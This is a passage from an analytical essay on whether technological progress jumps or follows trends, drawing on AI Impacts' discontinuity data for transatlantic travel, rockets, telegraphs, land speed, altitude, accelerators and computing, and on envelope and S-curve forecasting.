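| Alcock and Brown's bomber, 1919 | 122 | 351 years | 1913 |
| Focke-Wulf Condor, 1938 | 200 | 19 years | 1921 |
| Lockheed Constellation, 1945 | 331 | 25 years | 1929 |
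| Concorde, 1973 | 1,191 | 19 years | 1957 |
| SR-71, 1974 | 1,806 | 21 years | 1965 |

Racing aircraft flew short courses without passengers or much fuel, so these speeds are not directly comparable. The racing speeds do show that designers could already build aircraft that fast but still had to give them enough range. The delay varied from 6 to 17 years, which is too much for a precise forecast, but someone who followed racing speeds would not have been astonished by any of the five crossings.

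The Atlantic record also depended on whether anyone tried to break it. AI Impacts found no new record in the 15 years before Concorde. In 1979 an airliner built in 1965 made the fastest subsonic crossing, apparently without much planning, so somebody could probably have done it earlier. When nobody tries to break a record, it falls behind what is possible, and the next serious attempt makes progress look more abrupt. The effect is small here, since Concorde would still have been about 20 years ahead if an airliner had made the same crossing in 1965.

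To forecast the date of the first flight across the Atlantic, an observer had to follow range as well as speed. The longest flight of 1909 covered 146 miles, and by June 1914 the record was 1,181. At a steady percentage growth rate, the record would have reached 1,884 miles, the distance Alcock and Brown later flew, by about the middle of 1915. If it had grown in a straight line, it would have reached that distance by 1917. By 1914 the aeroplane's speed and range records were public, and at least one newspaper, the *Daily Mail*, had thought a crossing likely enough to offer a large prize for it, which it suspended during the war.

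### Which carriers an observer had to follow in 1903

This was much harder to see in 1903. At that point, at least three kinds of carrier might have held the Atlantic record in 1919: liners, airships and aeroplanes. Liners held it until then, and for the first few years an observer who ignored aircraft would have predicted the record well. Between 1900 and 1909 it rose by three knots, faster than its long-run average, after the British government lent the Cunard Line £2.5 million to build the *Lusitania* and *Mauretania* and granted it £150,000 a year.

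Even within shipping, it was hard to pick the next record holder. The *City of Rome* and the *Kaiser Friedrich* so disappointed their owners that they sent the ships back to the builders. Other companies stopped competing on speed. White Star decided that passengers would accept an extra day at sea in return for comfort, and the *Mauretania*'s record stood among liners for twenty years. The ship trend after 1909 is therefore slow partly because of what companies chose to build.

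Airships looked more promising than aeroplanes for some time. On 8 January 1908 Count Zeppelin announced plans for an airship that would carry 100 passengers. Five days later Henri Farman won a prize for flying an aeroplane in a circle of at least one kilometre. That week, someone could reasonably have predicted that airships rather than aeroplanes would carry people across an ocean. A British airship crossed the Atlantic in July 1919, a few weeks after Alcock and Brown's aeroplane, but much more slowly.

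Of the three candidates, one took the record, one lost it and one never held it. The true number of failures is probably higher, because this count covers only the carriers people still remember. Alcock and Brown's flight shows only that an aeroplane could make the journey once. Liners kept carrying passengers in regular service, and kept setting new records among themselves until 1952.

### The R-7 and earlier rockets

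The R-7 first flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957. AI Impacts is unsure how fast it went, but thinks it averaged at least 5,000 knots and probably about 10,000. Either speed would be a large jump, because any speed of 2,314 knots or more would have put the missile at least a century ahead of aircraft. AI Impacts's figures imply a trend of roughly 19 knots a year, which would put even 5,000 knots about 240 years ahead.

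A rocket that slow could not have crossed the ocean. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so like a thrown stone it needs a certain speed to cover a certain distance. If it leaves the ground at 45 degrees, and the effects of air and the Earth's curvature are ignored, the relation is:

horizontal speed = √(gravitational acceleration × range ÷ 2)

At 2,314 knots, a ballistic missile would land less than 300 km away. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, so any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic in 1957 had to be more than 300 years ahead of AI Impacts' trend. An aeroplane with enough range to cross in 1919 could still have been slow, but a ballistic missile's range depends almost entirely on its speed.

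Grace adds that the jump was not inevitable at every date, since it might not have happened if rockets had improved no faster than aeroplanes. But she argues that somebody who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast that the weapons record would jump as soon as rockets had intercontinental range.

To test this, an observer needs a curve for rockets. AI Impacts' altitude data includes flights by the V-2, the German rocket of the Second World War, that reached 85 km in 1942 and 174.6 km in 1944. A projectile launched straight up needs a speed of about 3,600 knots to reach 174.6 km. Launched at 45 degrees with the same speed, it would travel about 350 km at a horizontal speed of about 2,500 knots. The same calculation for the 1942 flight gives a horizontal speed of about 1,800 knots. These estimates are rough because a real rocket meets air resistance and fires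 its engine during part of the climb, but they put the V-2 far above the 288 knots at which a Constellation crossed the Atlantic in 1945.

Rocket aircraft are another possible predecessor to the R-7. A German one reached 624 miles an hour in 1941, and an American one reached 2,094 in 1956. The R-7's lead over the earlier trend varies enormously depending on which predecessor is chosen and what shape the trend is assumed to have.

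| Predecessor of the R-7 | Straight-line trend | Steady percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft crossing the Atlantic | about 500 years ahead | about 80 years ahead |
| Rocket aircraft, 1941 to 1956 | about 95 years ahead | about 20 years ahead |
| V-2 rockets, 1942 and 1944 | about 6 years ahead | about 5 years late |

To an engineer, the V-2 is the natural predecessor, because it was also an unpiloted ballistic missile. But two flights make a very poor trend, and the greater height in 1944 may only mean the Germans fired the rocket more steeply. An observer who extrapolated from those flights anyway would have expected a rocket to reach 7,000 knots in about 1950 on the percentage trend, or 1956 on the straight line.

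Grace is right about the size of the jump, and an observer could have forecast it without a trend. Anyone who believed that an ocean-crossing missile was coming could have calculated its minimum speed from the range, much as the MAUD Committee calculated the power of a uranium bomb. The date was harder to forecast, and the observer also had to choose ballistic missiles over bombers and cruise missiles, which fly on wings under power. A cruise missile would have produced a far smaller jump. The fastest supersonic cruise missile that AI Impacts mentions, a modern design, flies at 1,867 knots, which is below the speed needed for a hundred-year lead.

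The jump also looks different if time is measured from a commander's order to launch. By Grace's figures, the missile cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. But according to New Space Economy (2026), a website on the space industry, the R-7 took up to 20 hours to prepare, which is longer than the aircraft's whole flight. Its huge launch sites were also impossible to hide from American spy planes, and the Soviet Union soon replaced it with better missiles. The short flight still gave the people under attack very little warning, but a government that hoped to retaliate quickly got much of the gain only with later missiles.

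### A speed chart from 1953

At least one organisation is supposed to have drawn the relevant curve in advance. On his blog, The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reports that in 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest aircraft. He takes the story from the writer Damien Broderick, who says that the Air Force charted "the curves and metacurves of speed" and could hardly believe the result, which pointed to machines capable of reaching orbit. The R-7 put the first satellite into orbit four years later.

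If the story is accurate, the chart is the kind of advance record needed to judge whether hindsight is at work. But Broderick published it more than forty years after the event, and people are more likely to retell a forecast that came true than one that failed.

The official speed records do not obviously lead to such a forecast either. They rose from 60 km/h in 1905 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, or about 6.5% a year. At that rate, they would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, in about 2003. If the series ends instead with the 2,655 km/h that Chuck Yeager flew in a rocket aircraft in December 1953, the date moves to about 1983.

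To get a date near 1957, the Air Force must have drawn something steeper than either of these. Broderick's "metacurves" may have been curves through the successive records of propellers, jets and rockets, on the assumption that each new kind of engine would improve faster than the last. If so, the Air Force was forecasting how often new technologies would arrive. That is a bolder forecast than the one Grace has in mind, because her observer only has to extend the curve of an existing technology.

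### The telegraph and the length of the message

The telegraph jumps are the largest of the four, and their size depends heavily on the length of the message. The first cable, in 1858, took more than 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, or about six words an hour. Ships took more than a week, so the cable was much faster for short messages, but Grace calculates that anything over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

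AI Impacts admits that its choice of 140 characters is somewhat arbitrary. The following results are for other lengths, using the same cable and ship trend and counting each word as six characters, including the space after it.

| Length of message | Jump in 1858 |
|---|---|
| 10 words | about 4,900 years |
| 140 characters, or about 23 words | 2,085 years |
| 98 words | about 450 years |
| 1,400 words | none |

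The ten-word figure probably best reflects how people used the telegraph, at least after 1866. According to Pingdom's company blog post *Transatlantic cable handled 8 words a minute in 1866*, the second cable initially had a ten-word minimum and cost $10 a word. Few customers would have sent 1,400 words at that price. The price also kept most people from benefiting, which a record of the fastest possible message does not show.

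The second cable carried eight words a minute, about eighty times faster than the first, but its jump was smaller, equal to 1,335 years of earlier progress compared with 2,085. This is probably because the earlier trend now included the leap of 1858. Averaging the message record from 1841 to 1858, with that leap included, raises the rate of progress from about 0.2 knots a year to nearly 30. At that rate, an eighty-fold gain equals about 1,400 years of progress, close to AI Impacts' figure.

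But the first cable had failed after six weeks, and for the next eight years messages had to cross the Atlantic by ship again. Compared with the ships in use in 1866, the second cable was well over 100,000 years ahead. As with the tallest structures, the result depends on whether a record still counts after the thing that set it is gone.

The transatlantic cables look much less abrupt when compared with earlier telegraphs. Telegraph lines had worked on land for years, and a submarine cable had linked England and France since 1851. A record limited to communication across the Atlantic excludes these, along with older systems such as the semaphore, which passed signals between towers within sight of each other. AI Impacts expected such a narrow measure to make a jump more likely. When it instead multiplied the amount of information a system could carry by the distance it could carry it, the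 record for all telecommunications from 1840 to 2015 contained no jump of more than ten years.

An observer who knew about the land lines could see what a telegraph across the Atlantic would do, but nobody could tell from them whether so long a cable would work. The American businessman Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts, of which only two produced a working cable. In 1865 a cable broke after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it. The ship *Great Eastern* finally succeeded. Grace suspects that without Field's persistence and fundraising the connection might have come years later, though she thinks this would hardly have changed the size of either jump.

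The telegraph gave people waiting for transatlantic news in 1866 a real gain, whichever earlier technology a researcher later compared it with. How surprising the gain was depended on what they had been following. A shipping clerk who knew only the speeds of liners had no reason to expect it, while a telegraph engineer had been waiting for it since at least 1858. By 1914, newspapers had printed enough about aeroplanes for any careful reader to expect a transatlantic flight. The wartime rocket tests that preceded the R-7 missile were secret, so for some years few people could have plotted the trend leading to it.

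## Land speed records and particle accelerators: one trend or one per technology

After collecting the best performance at each date, a researcher still has to decide whether to fit one line to all the records or a separate line to each period. AI Impacts tried both in *Historic trends in land speed records*, which tracks the highest speed anyone has driven. No record was as much as ten years ahead of trend when the trend was one straight line, but four were when it was several straight lines, by 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

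### Jet cars

The two results differ because each comes from dividing by a different rate. The first official record, in 1898, was 39 miles an hour. In September 1963 Craig Breedlove drove a jet-powered car, the *Spirit of America*, at 407 miles an hour. The record had risen by about 5.7 miles an hour a year on average, so on a single trend line a car had to beat the last record by about 57 miles an hour to be ten years ahead.

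Progress had been much slower than that just before the jets arrived. Lobner writes in *Farewell, Craig Breedlove! Thanks for the Inspiration and the Memories* that the record Breedlove beat had stood since 1947. AI Impacts puts the rate in the years before 1964 at only 1.8 miles an hour a year. At that rate, a jump of about 22 miles an hour equals 12 years of progress.

The record then rose by 164 miles an hour a year until late 1965, as Breedlove and his rival Art Arfons took it from each other. Breedlove passed 600 miles an hour that November. The total gain was very large, but it came in steps, and Grace explains that no step was far from the average progress since the first record. The British jet car *Thrust SSC* made the jumps of 25 and 13 years in 1997, when it set the last two records on the list. By then the trend was slow again, since the record had risen by only about 33 miles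 an hour in the previous 32 years.

Someone following the sport could have identified the break in the trend almost as soon as it happened, but not when the first jet car appeared. Breedlove's 1963 record was not a jump, and AI Impacts does not count it as part of the faster period. The evidence came in October 1964, when jet cars broke the record five times. Even an observer who waited for a third fast record before accepting a new trend would have waited only a few weeks.

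The FIA, which governs motor racing, did not accept Breedlove's 1963 record because his car had three wheels and its engine did not drive the wheels. For a time there were three competing land speed records. On 11 December 1964 the FIA and its motorcycling counterpart, the FIM, agreed to recognise the highest speed by any vehicle on wheels. AI Impacts used a list that also applies this rule to the preceding year. Someone following only the FIA's record for wheel-driven cars would have seen neither of the 1964 jumps.

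A jet aircraft had reached 1,132 miles an hour by 1956, so a car builder had no reason to think that 400 was near the limit of a jet engine. But the builder could not tell from aircraft records whether a car could stay on the ground at such speeds.

Even a forecast that placed the break in the trend correctly would not have stayed accurate for long. At 164 mph a year, the record would have risen from 600 mph in November 1965 to 763 mph within twelve months. It did not reach 763 mph until October 1997, when *Thrust SSC* set it.

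### Pellets in space

The altitude record involved more kinds of machine and had much larger jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) tracks the greatest height above its launch site that an object has reached by any man-made means.

| Year | Object | Height | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Balloon | 4 km | 1,032 years |
| 1803 | Balloon | 7.28 km | 1,693 years |
| 1918 | Shell from the Paris Gun | 42.3 km | 227 years |
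| 1942 | V-2 rocket | 85 km | 120 years |
| 1944 | V-2 rocket | 174.6 km | 11 years |
| 1957 | Pellets, after one day | 864,000 km | 35 years |

The early part of the series is guesswork. AI Impacts estimates that the record before balloons was about 2.5 km, reached in 1280 by debris from an exploding gunpowder store, but it cannot rule out that ancient kites flew nearly as high. It argues that the first balloon jump would still be large if earlier progress had been ten times faster or slower than it assumed.

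The series also depends on someone thinking to include the right objects. In October 1957 the astronomer Fritz Zwicky and his colleagues used a rocket and explosive charges to fire centimetre-sized pellets away from the Earth. At least one apparently went into orbit around the Sun. AI Impacts did not at first think to look for such objects, and says it might have missed the pellets if it had considered only space probes.

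Within a day, by its estimate, the pellets were more than 600 times farther away than anything before them. Counting their eventual distance at once, instead of the distance after a day, raises the jump from 35 years to 66. But the pellets were not 600 times faster than earlier rockets. Ignoring air resistance, an object launched straight up at speed v reaches this height:

height = Earth's radius × v² ÷ (e² − v²)

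Here e is the escape speed, about 11.2 km a second. The height grows without limit as v approaches e. If the 600-fold figure is right, the earlier record was at most 1,440 km, which requires a launch speed of about 4.8 km a second. AI Impacts estimates that the pellets were still moving at about 10 km a second after escaping the Earth's gravity, so they must have started at about 15 km a second. A threefold gain in launch speed therefore produced a 600-fold gain in height within a day of launch. A plot of launch speed would have shown a much smaller advance.

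Grace suggests that the pellets might not be surprising when measured against the trend for liquid-fuel rockets alone. AI Impacts' figures do not support this if that trend starts with the V-2, because rockets already held the overall record from 1942. Between 1942 and 1957 the record rose from 85 km to at most 1,440 km, doubling about every 3.7 years. At that rate, a 600-fold gain is 9.2 doublings, or about 34 years of progress, which is almost the same as the published jump.

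A trend line for rockets has to begin before they held the altitude record. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuel rocket rose about 12.5 metres in 1926. A steady percentage trend from that flight to 1957 puts the pellets about 17 years ahead, which is still a jump but half the published one. The V-2's lead shrinks far more. Goddard's highest flight reached about 2.7 km in 1937, and on a trend through his two flights, the V-2 of 1942 was less than two years early, instead of 120. An observer in 1937 could have drawn that line only by taking seriously a rocket that had flown less than half as high as a balloon did in 1803.

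Restricting the record to people changes the result again. In a separate series for the highest altitude a person has reached, AI Impacts finds that Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight was 23 years ahead of the trend. Apollo 8, which carried three astronauts to the Moon in 1968, went more than a thousand times higher but was only five years ahead, presumably because by then the trend included other space flights.

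### Livingston's chart of particle accelerators

The record energy of particle accelerators rose steadily for half a century, while each kind of machine levelled off. An accelerator uses electric fields to push charged particles to high speeds, usually so that physicists can study their collisions. Physicists measure the particles' energy in electronvolts (eV). An MeV is a million eV, a GeV is a billion and a TeV is a trillion.

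The physicist M. Stanley Livingston introduced a chart that plots accelerator energy against time, with a separate curve for each type of accelerator.

| Kind of machine | Example | Year | Beam energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage generator | Cockcroft and Walton's, Cambridge | 1932 | under 1 MeV |
| Cyclotron | 60-inch, Berkeley | 1939 | under 20 MeV |
| Synchrocyclotron | 184-inch, Berkeley | 1946 | about 200 MeV |
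| Proton synchrotron, weak focusing | Bevatron, Berkeley | 1954 | about 6 GeV |
| Proton synchrotron, strong focusing | Proton Synchrotron, CERN | 1959 | about 28 GeV |
| Same kind | Main Ring, Fermilab | 1976 | 500 GeV |
| Colliding beams | Intersecting Storage Rings, CERN | 1971 | equivalent to about 1,900 GeV |

Each kind of accelerator met its own obstacle. High-voltage generators broke down electrically before they reached 1 MeV. Cyclotrons avoided this by giving the particles many small pushes, but as the particles approached the speed of light, they fell out of step with the pushes. The synchrocyclotron corrected the timing. Strong focusing later kept the beam narrower, which allowed bigger rings with affordable magnets.

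Colliding beams changed what a given amount of energy could achieve. When a fast proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Two protons meeting head-on waste almost none. To put both arrangements on one chart, physicists ask how much energy a single beam would need to produce the same collision with a stationary proton:

equivalent beam energy ≈ (collision energy)² ÷ (2 × 0.938 GeV)

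The Intersecting Storage Rings produced collisions of just over 60 GeV, which this formula converts to about 1,900 GeV. Fermilab's 500 GeV beam produced collisions of only about 31 GeV.

In *Needs versus means in high-energy physics*, Panofsky (1980), director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, reported that the accelerator energies on his chart had risen tenfold about every seven years since the early 1930s. His text applies this rate to collision energy, but his chart plots equivalent beam energy. In *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*, Tigner (1981), a physicist at Cornell, counted a ten-million-fold increase in equivalent beam energy over fifty years, which is the same rate. Collision energy rises as the square root of equivalent beam energy, so each tenfold increase in collision energy took about fourteen years.

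In *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020), AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress. It used data from a Livingston chart in a Cornell course to calculate particle energy, collision energy and the Lorentz factor (the amount by which time slows for a fast-moving particle), then fitted a single exponential to each.

The trend was so fast that a machine had to be extraordinary to count as a jump. Ten years of progress multiplied the equivalent beam energy by about 27. With the change to colliding beams, the Intersecting Storage Rings raised the record about 25-fold from the 76 GeV that the Soviet synchrotron at Serpukhov had reached in 1967. If we credit them with their full energy from their opening in 1971, they were about six years ahead of the trend. A 25-fold gain in explosive power in 1945 would have been nearly 3,000 years ahead of the trend for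 chemical explosives.

A physicist in 1939 would have forecast better from the whole chart than from cyclotrons alone. But some kinds of machine kept improving for a long time. *What can we expect from future accelerators*, a lecture from a 1981 summer school, separately charted colliders that use electrons and positrons, the electron's antimatter counterpart. Their energy had grown exponentially even though they all used the same technology, the storage ring.

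### Optical fibre and a curve that bends upward

In telecommunications, the record for information rate multiplied by distance also looks smooth, but only if progress before each new system is treated as double exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself grew exponentially. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) shows that optical fibre was 27 years ahead of an exponential trend, but not as much as ten years ahead of a double exponential one.

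The group prefers the double exponential because it fits the data better. But those data include fibre and everything after it, and an observer in 1975 had only the earlier part. Similarly, fitting a hyperbola to British warships reduced the *Great Eastern*'s lead from 416 years to 11. Almost any new technology will fit the trend if the curve is steep enough, and a researcher who has already seen the technology knows how steep to make the curve.

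AI Impacts has a better argument for doubting the 27-year jump, which is that its data came from a chart that left out small improvements to each kind of system. The most advanced copper coaxial system of 1975 carried 274 million bits a second over about 1 km before the signal needed a boost. The first commercial fibre system carried 45 million bits a second over as much as 10 km. Multiplying millions of bits a second by kilometres gives 274 for coaxial and 450 for fibre, so fibre was ahead by a factor of about 1.6. Coaxial systems had been improving by around 11% a year, so this was a lead of about five years. AI Impacts allows for a factor of two, or about six years.

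Fibre compared only with earlier fibre had no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1975 and 2000. The total capacity of transatlantic cables had none between 1956 and 2018 either, although the cables changed from copper to fibre. Capacity grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001 and then stagnated for about fifteen years, perhaps because companies had built too much during the dot-com boom. AI Impacts added a warning in 2023 that its telecommunications page contains uncorrected errors, but thinks they are unlikely to change the overall finding.

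### How an envelope can be smoother than its parts

Suppose every new technology starts at the current record, raises it tenfold over seven years and then stops improving. If a successor arrives every seven years, the envelope is a perfect exponential. It can continue for a century, even though no technology improves for more than seven years.

Suppose one successor arrives seven years late. The envelope stays flat for those years and then resumes its old rate of growth, which does not count as a jump. If the successor arrives on time but begins at a hundred times the current record, the envelope gains fourteen years of progress at once.

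A smooth envelope therefore requires successors to arrive regularly and to start near the existing record. Accelerators met both conditions fairly well for fifty years. Tigner notes that physicists recognised the potential of colliding beams long before they had the technology to use them, so they already had the idea when synchrotrons became expensive. Cost probably also limited the size of each step, since a laboratory that could build a machine ten times more powerful than the last one usually could not afford one a thousand times more powerful.

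Aircraft crossing the Atlantic failed the second condition, and the atomic bomb failed it by a wider margin. Jet cars did start near the existing record, but they improved so much faster than earlier cars that the envelope steepened abruptly.

Grace had expected the records of narrow categories to be more uneven than those of broad ones, since combining many categories should average out the unevenness. She doubted this after noticing that jumps and sudden changes of rate often occur where a smooth narrow trend overtakes a broader one. The broader trend is an envelope, which follows the best of its categories instead of averaging them, so a single fast technology can change its course.

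The measure also has to be one that people were trying to improve. Lienhard (1979), a mechanical engineer who studied rates of technological improvement, made this a condition for choosing a measure and gave the speed of transport as a clear example. Altitude is less suitable by this standard, at least for artillery. The Germans built the Paris Gun to bombard a city about 75 miles away, and its shells flew very high as a consequence of that range.

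### The first envelope forecasts

Someone who extends an envelope into the future assumes that inventors will keep producing successor technologies at the old rate, but doesn't have to say what those technologies will be. People were already doing this by the 1950s. *The Technium* describes an Air Force speed chart from 1953. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described the chart earlier, in his essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (about 1961), and was better placed to know about it because he worked closely with a former chief of the office that made it. He wrote that the officers drew it to persuade people that space flight was coming. The chart predicted orbital speed for late 1957 and escape speed soon afterwards.

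Stine also described the method, starting with a person walking at 4 miles an hour and continuing through horses, ships, trains, aeroplanes and rockets. Each kind of transport improved quickly and then levelled off, but the combined curve bent upward even on graph paper that turns exponential growth into a straight line. This supports the guess that Broderick's "metacurves" ran through the records of successive technologies.

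However, Stine wrote his account eight years after the chart, and his own figures do not lead to 1957. He gives a train that reached 128 miles an hour in 1905, an aeroplane that reached twice the speed of sound in 1952, and a curve that becomes infinite in 1982. A hyperbola that fits all three does not reach orbital speed until the early 1970s. The officers may have included unpiloted rockets, which had flown much faster than aeroplanes by 1953, or Stine may have remembered the prediction as more exact than it was.

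For the next few years, the curve was nevertheless more accurate than many experts. Soon after the first satellite, the director of a planetarium predicted a piloted rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion at the start of 1958 and did not expect a person in orbit until the 1970s. Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969.

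Stine then extended the curve and forecast nearly infinite speeds for piloted vehicles by 1982, though he worried that this might be too conservative. Other curves led him to expect that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that people born after 2000 would live forever unless they had an accident. In 1982 the human speed record was still about 24,800 miles an hour, set on Apollo 10 in 1969.

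The method became respectable during the 1960s. Ralph Lenz wrote a thesis at MIT, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (1959), and Robert Ayres, who had worked at the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, published a chapter on envelope curves in 1968. The Hudson Institute defended simple extrapolation. It recommended extending current trends "with the rate of innovation included" and claimed that journalists had often done better this way than very skilled scientists and engineers. By 1977, when Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting* surveyed the field for a NATO advisory group, envelope curves were one of its standard methods. Hetman warned that all projection assumes the underlying conditions will continue.

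The main argument for trusting an envelope curve over an expert was that experts focus too much on present obstacles. Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, said that when people compared old forecasts of aircraft, engines and radar with what happened, they invariably found that the engineers had been too cautious. The engineers had expected the curve to flatten because their immediate problems looked so hard. Clauser may well have been right about those fields, but they were ones where the curve had kept rising.

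Accelerators are a fairer test, because the physicists recorded their doubts before anyone knew how the trend would turn out. In *Problems and advances in high-energy accelerator design* (1964), Laslett declined to show the kind of chart that "purports to indicate" that ever-higher energies are inevitable. The trend continued for many more years, so anyone who took his remark as a forecast would have been wrong for some time.

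By 1980 the doubts were more specific. Panofsky calculated that the machines then planned would continue the exponential for at least another decade, but said that going much further would need new ideas. Tigner worried about cost. In fifty years the cost per unit of energy had fallen about a million-fold while energy had risen ten-million-fold, so the most powerful machine cost about ten times as much. He extended the chart to the end of the century and called it "a gross overstatement" to say that the path there was clear. Magnets expected within about five years would give a little less than 0.5 GeV per metre of accelerator, so a 20 TeV machine would need more than 40 km of apparatus.

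Panofsky's ten-year forecast held up. CERN achieved collisions above 500 GeV in 1981, and Fermilab reached 1,800 GeV later in the decade. After that, the highest collision energies fell behind the trend. If collision energy had risen tenfold every fourteen years from 500 GeV in 1981, it would have reached 7 TeV around 1997 and 13.6 TeV around 2001. CERN's Large Hadron Collider reached those energies in 2010 and 2022. The United States had begun building a collider with two 20 TeV beams, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after its estimated cost rose steeply.

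The physicists who worried about cost identified the right problem a decade before the slowdown, when the chart still showed nothing wrong. AI Impacts found no jumps, which is compatible with the slowdown because its method detects only progress that arrives early.

### Kurzweil's five paradigms of computing

The best-known modern envelope is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's chart of computing in the twentieth century. He plotted how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The trend continues across all five paradigms, and its doubling time falls from about three years early in the century to about one year at the end. Kurzweil argues that when integrated circuits reach their limits, a sixth paradigm will take over, as the others did.

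He assembled the series already knowing which machines had led to modern computers. An observer in 1931 might instead have looked to analogue machines such as Vannevar Bush's differential analyser at MIT, which solved equations with turning shafts and wheels. It did not calculate with digits, so it has no natural place on a chart of calculations per second.

Omitting unsuccessful machines distorts an envelope less than it distorts the history of a single technology, because a machine that was never the best would not change the envelope. If Kurzweil omitted an early machine that was better than the ones he included, the early record was higher and later progress smaller than his chart shows. His choice of measure is more open to the charge of hindsight. Modern computers do outstandingly well on digital calculations per dollar, but a person in 1900 who wanted to follow the progress of machines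 that help people think could have chosen a different measure.

The economist William Nordhaus partly checked Kurzweil's curve in 2007, using a series that begins with manual calculation in the nineteenth century. He found that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. This confirms the enormous growth, although their data probably include some of the same machines. But Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, where Kurzweil drew a continuous acceleration. The choice between one curve and several is therefore as open for computing as it is for land speed, and it affects the forecast. Kurzweil's single trend has lasted a century through changes of paradigm, whereas Nordhaus's much faster trend began only in the 1940s, so the decades before it give little evidence about how long it will last.

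Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, objected in 2006 that Kurzweil's exponentials are the early parts of S-shaped curves, which will eventually flatten. Kurzweil can reply that he expects each paradigm to flatten and only the envelope across them to keep rising. Livingston's chart had the same structure in 1980, covering fifty years and at least as many changes of technology as Kurzweil's. Physicists could have used it to make the same argument then, about a decade before the trend began to fail. Anyone now looking for an envelope that outlived its technologies is likely to think of computing because its trend continued.

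## Lamps, printers, displays and disk drives: following a single technology's curve

Kurzweil and Modis disagreed about how long computing would keep improving, but both assumed that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. Richard Foster, a management consultant, popularised this idea in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). According to *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), a technology improves slowly while engineers are mastering it, then quickly as it attracts researchers and money, and slows again when it nears its limits or firms start investing in something else. In the textbook picture, a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it and stays ahead.

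If technologies behaved like this, an observer could predict the winner by estimating where each curve would flatten, and therefore how far it still had to rise.

### Estimating the ceiling from early data

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

performance = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the year in which performance reaches half the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exactly exponential, so early data contain very little information about L. The table compares two technologies that both start at 1, one with a ceiling of 100 and a k of 0.25, and the other with a ceiling of 1,000 and a k of 0.243.

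| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| 12 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| 16 | 35.5 | 46.6 |
| 20 | 60.0 | 114 |
| 30 | 94.8 | 595 |

For the first eight years, the two technologies never differ by more than about 1.3%, too little to notice in most historical records. Yet if an older rival stands at 200, the first technology will never pass it, while the second will in about year 23. By the time the data clearly separate the two, the first is already a third of the way to its ceiling.

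### Defining a technology before plotting it

Testing the S-curve also requires a rule for where one technology ends and another begins. If a researcher says a technology has ended wherever its curve flattens, and calls whatever grows next a new one, every technology will follow an S-curve.

Marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis avoided this circularity by defining technologies before they looked at the curves. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) treats a technology as a platform based on one scientific principle. Carbide and tungsten filaments both belong to incandescent lighting because both give light when a current heats them. Fluorescent lamps and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) work on different principles, so they count as separate technologies. Sood and Tellis included every technology that firms had ever sold in each market, even those that never grew beyond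 a niche.

Sood and Tellis applied this rule to several sets of technologies. *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004) used data on 23 technologies. Their 2005 journal article covered 14 technologies for computer memory, printers, display monitors and data transfer, and found no general S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply, and the curves of rival technologies crossed more than once or not at all. The 2010 paper extended the work to 36 technologies in seven markets, including lighting, recorded music and painkillers, and again found that most improved in irregular bursts.

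The textbook picture also matched the technologies' starting points poorly. The percentages in the 2010 paper imply that 29 of the technologies entered a market with an established rival. Of these, 17 started below the best existing technology and 12 started above it. Only six, about a fifth of the 29, started below it and later overtook it. In four cases, two in memory and two in lighting, a technology lost the lead and then regained it.

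Unlike the case of the transatlantic aeroplane, these figures include the contenders that failed. An observer who bet on every technology that started behind would have been right about one time in three. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the younger technologies have had less time to catch up. For example, the lighting data stop in 2000, before LEDs caught up.

The method still involves some hindsight. The researchers had to choose one main measure of performance for each market based on historical articles. They chose screen resolution for monitors, although liquid-crystal displays (LCDs) first appealed to buyers because they were compact. They also counted only technologies that reached the market, which leaves out any that failed in the laboratory.

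### Three predecessors for the LED

In lighting, the choice of predecessor can matter a lot even after everyone agrees on what the technologies are. The 2012 paper dates incandescent lamps to 1879, arc-discharge lamps to 1908, gas-discharge lamps to 1932 and LEDs to 1965 (1971 in the 2010 paper). Both kinds of discharge lamp pass a current through a gas, at high pressure in arc-discharge lamps and low pressure in gas-discharge lamps. Each produced more light per watt than the best existing lamp when it entered the market. Gas-discharge lamps then stagnated, and arc-discharge lamps overtook them through frequent improvements. After almost twenty years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again.

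Incandescent bulbs kept their lead in sales for decades after discharge lamps overtook them in efficiency. An analyst could therefore compare the LED with the incandescent bulb, which it replaced in people's homes, or with the most efficient earlier lamp, a discharge lamp.

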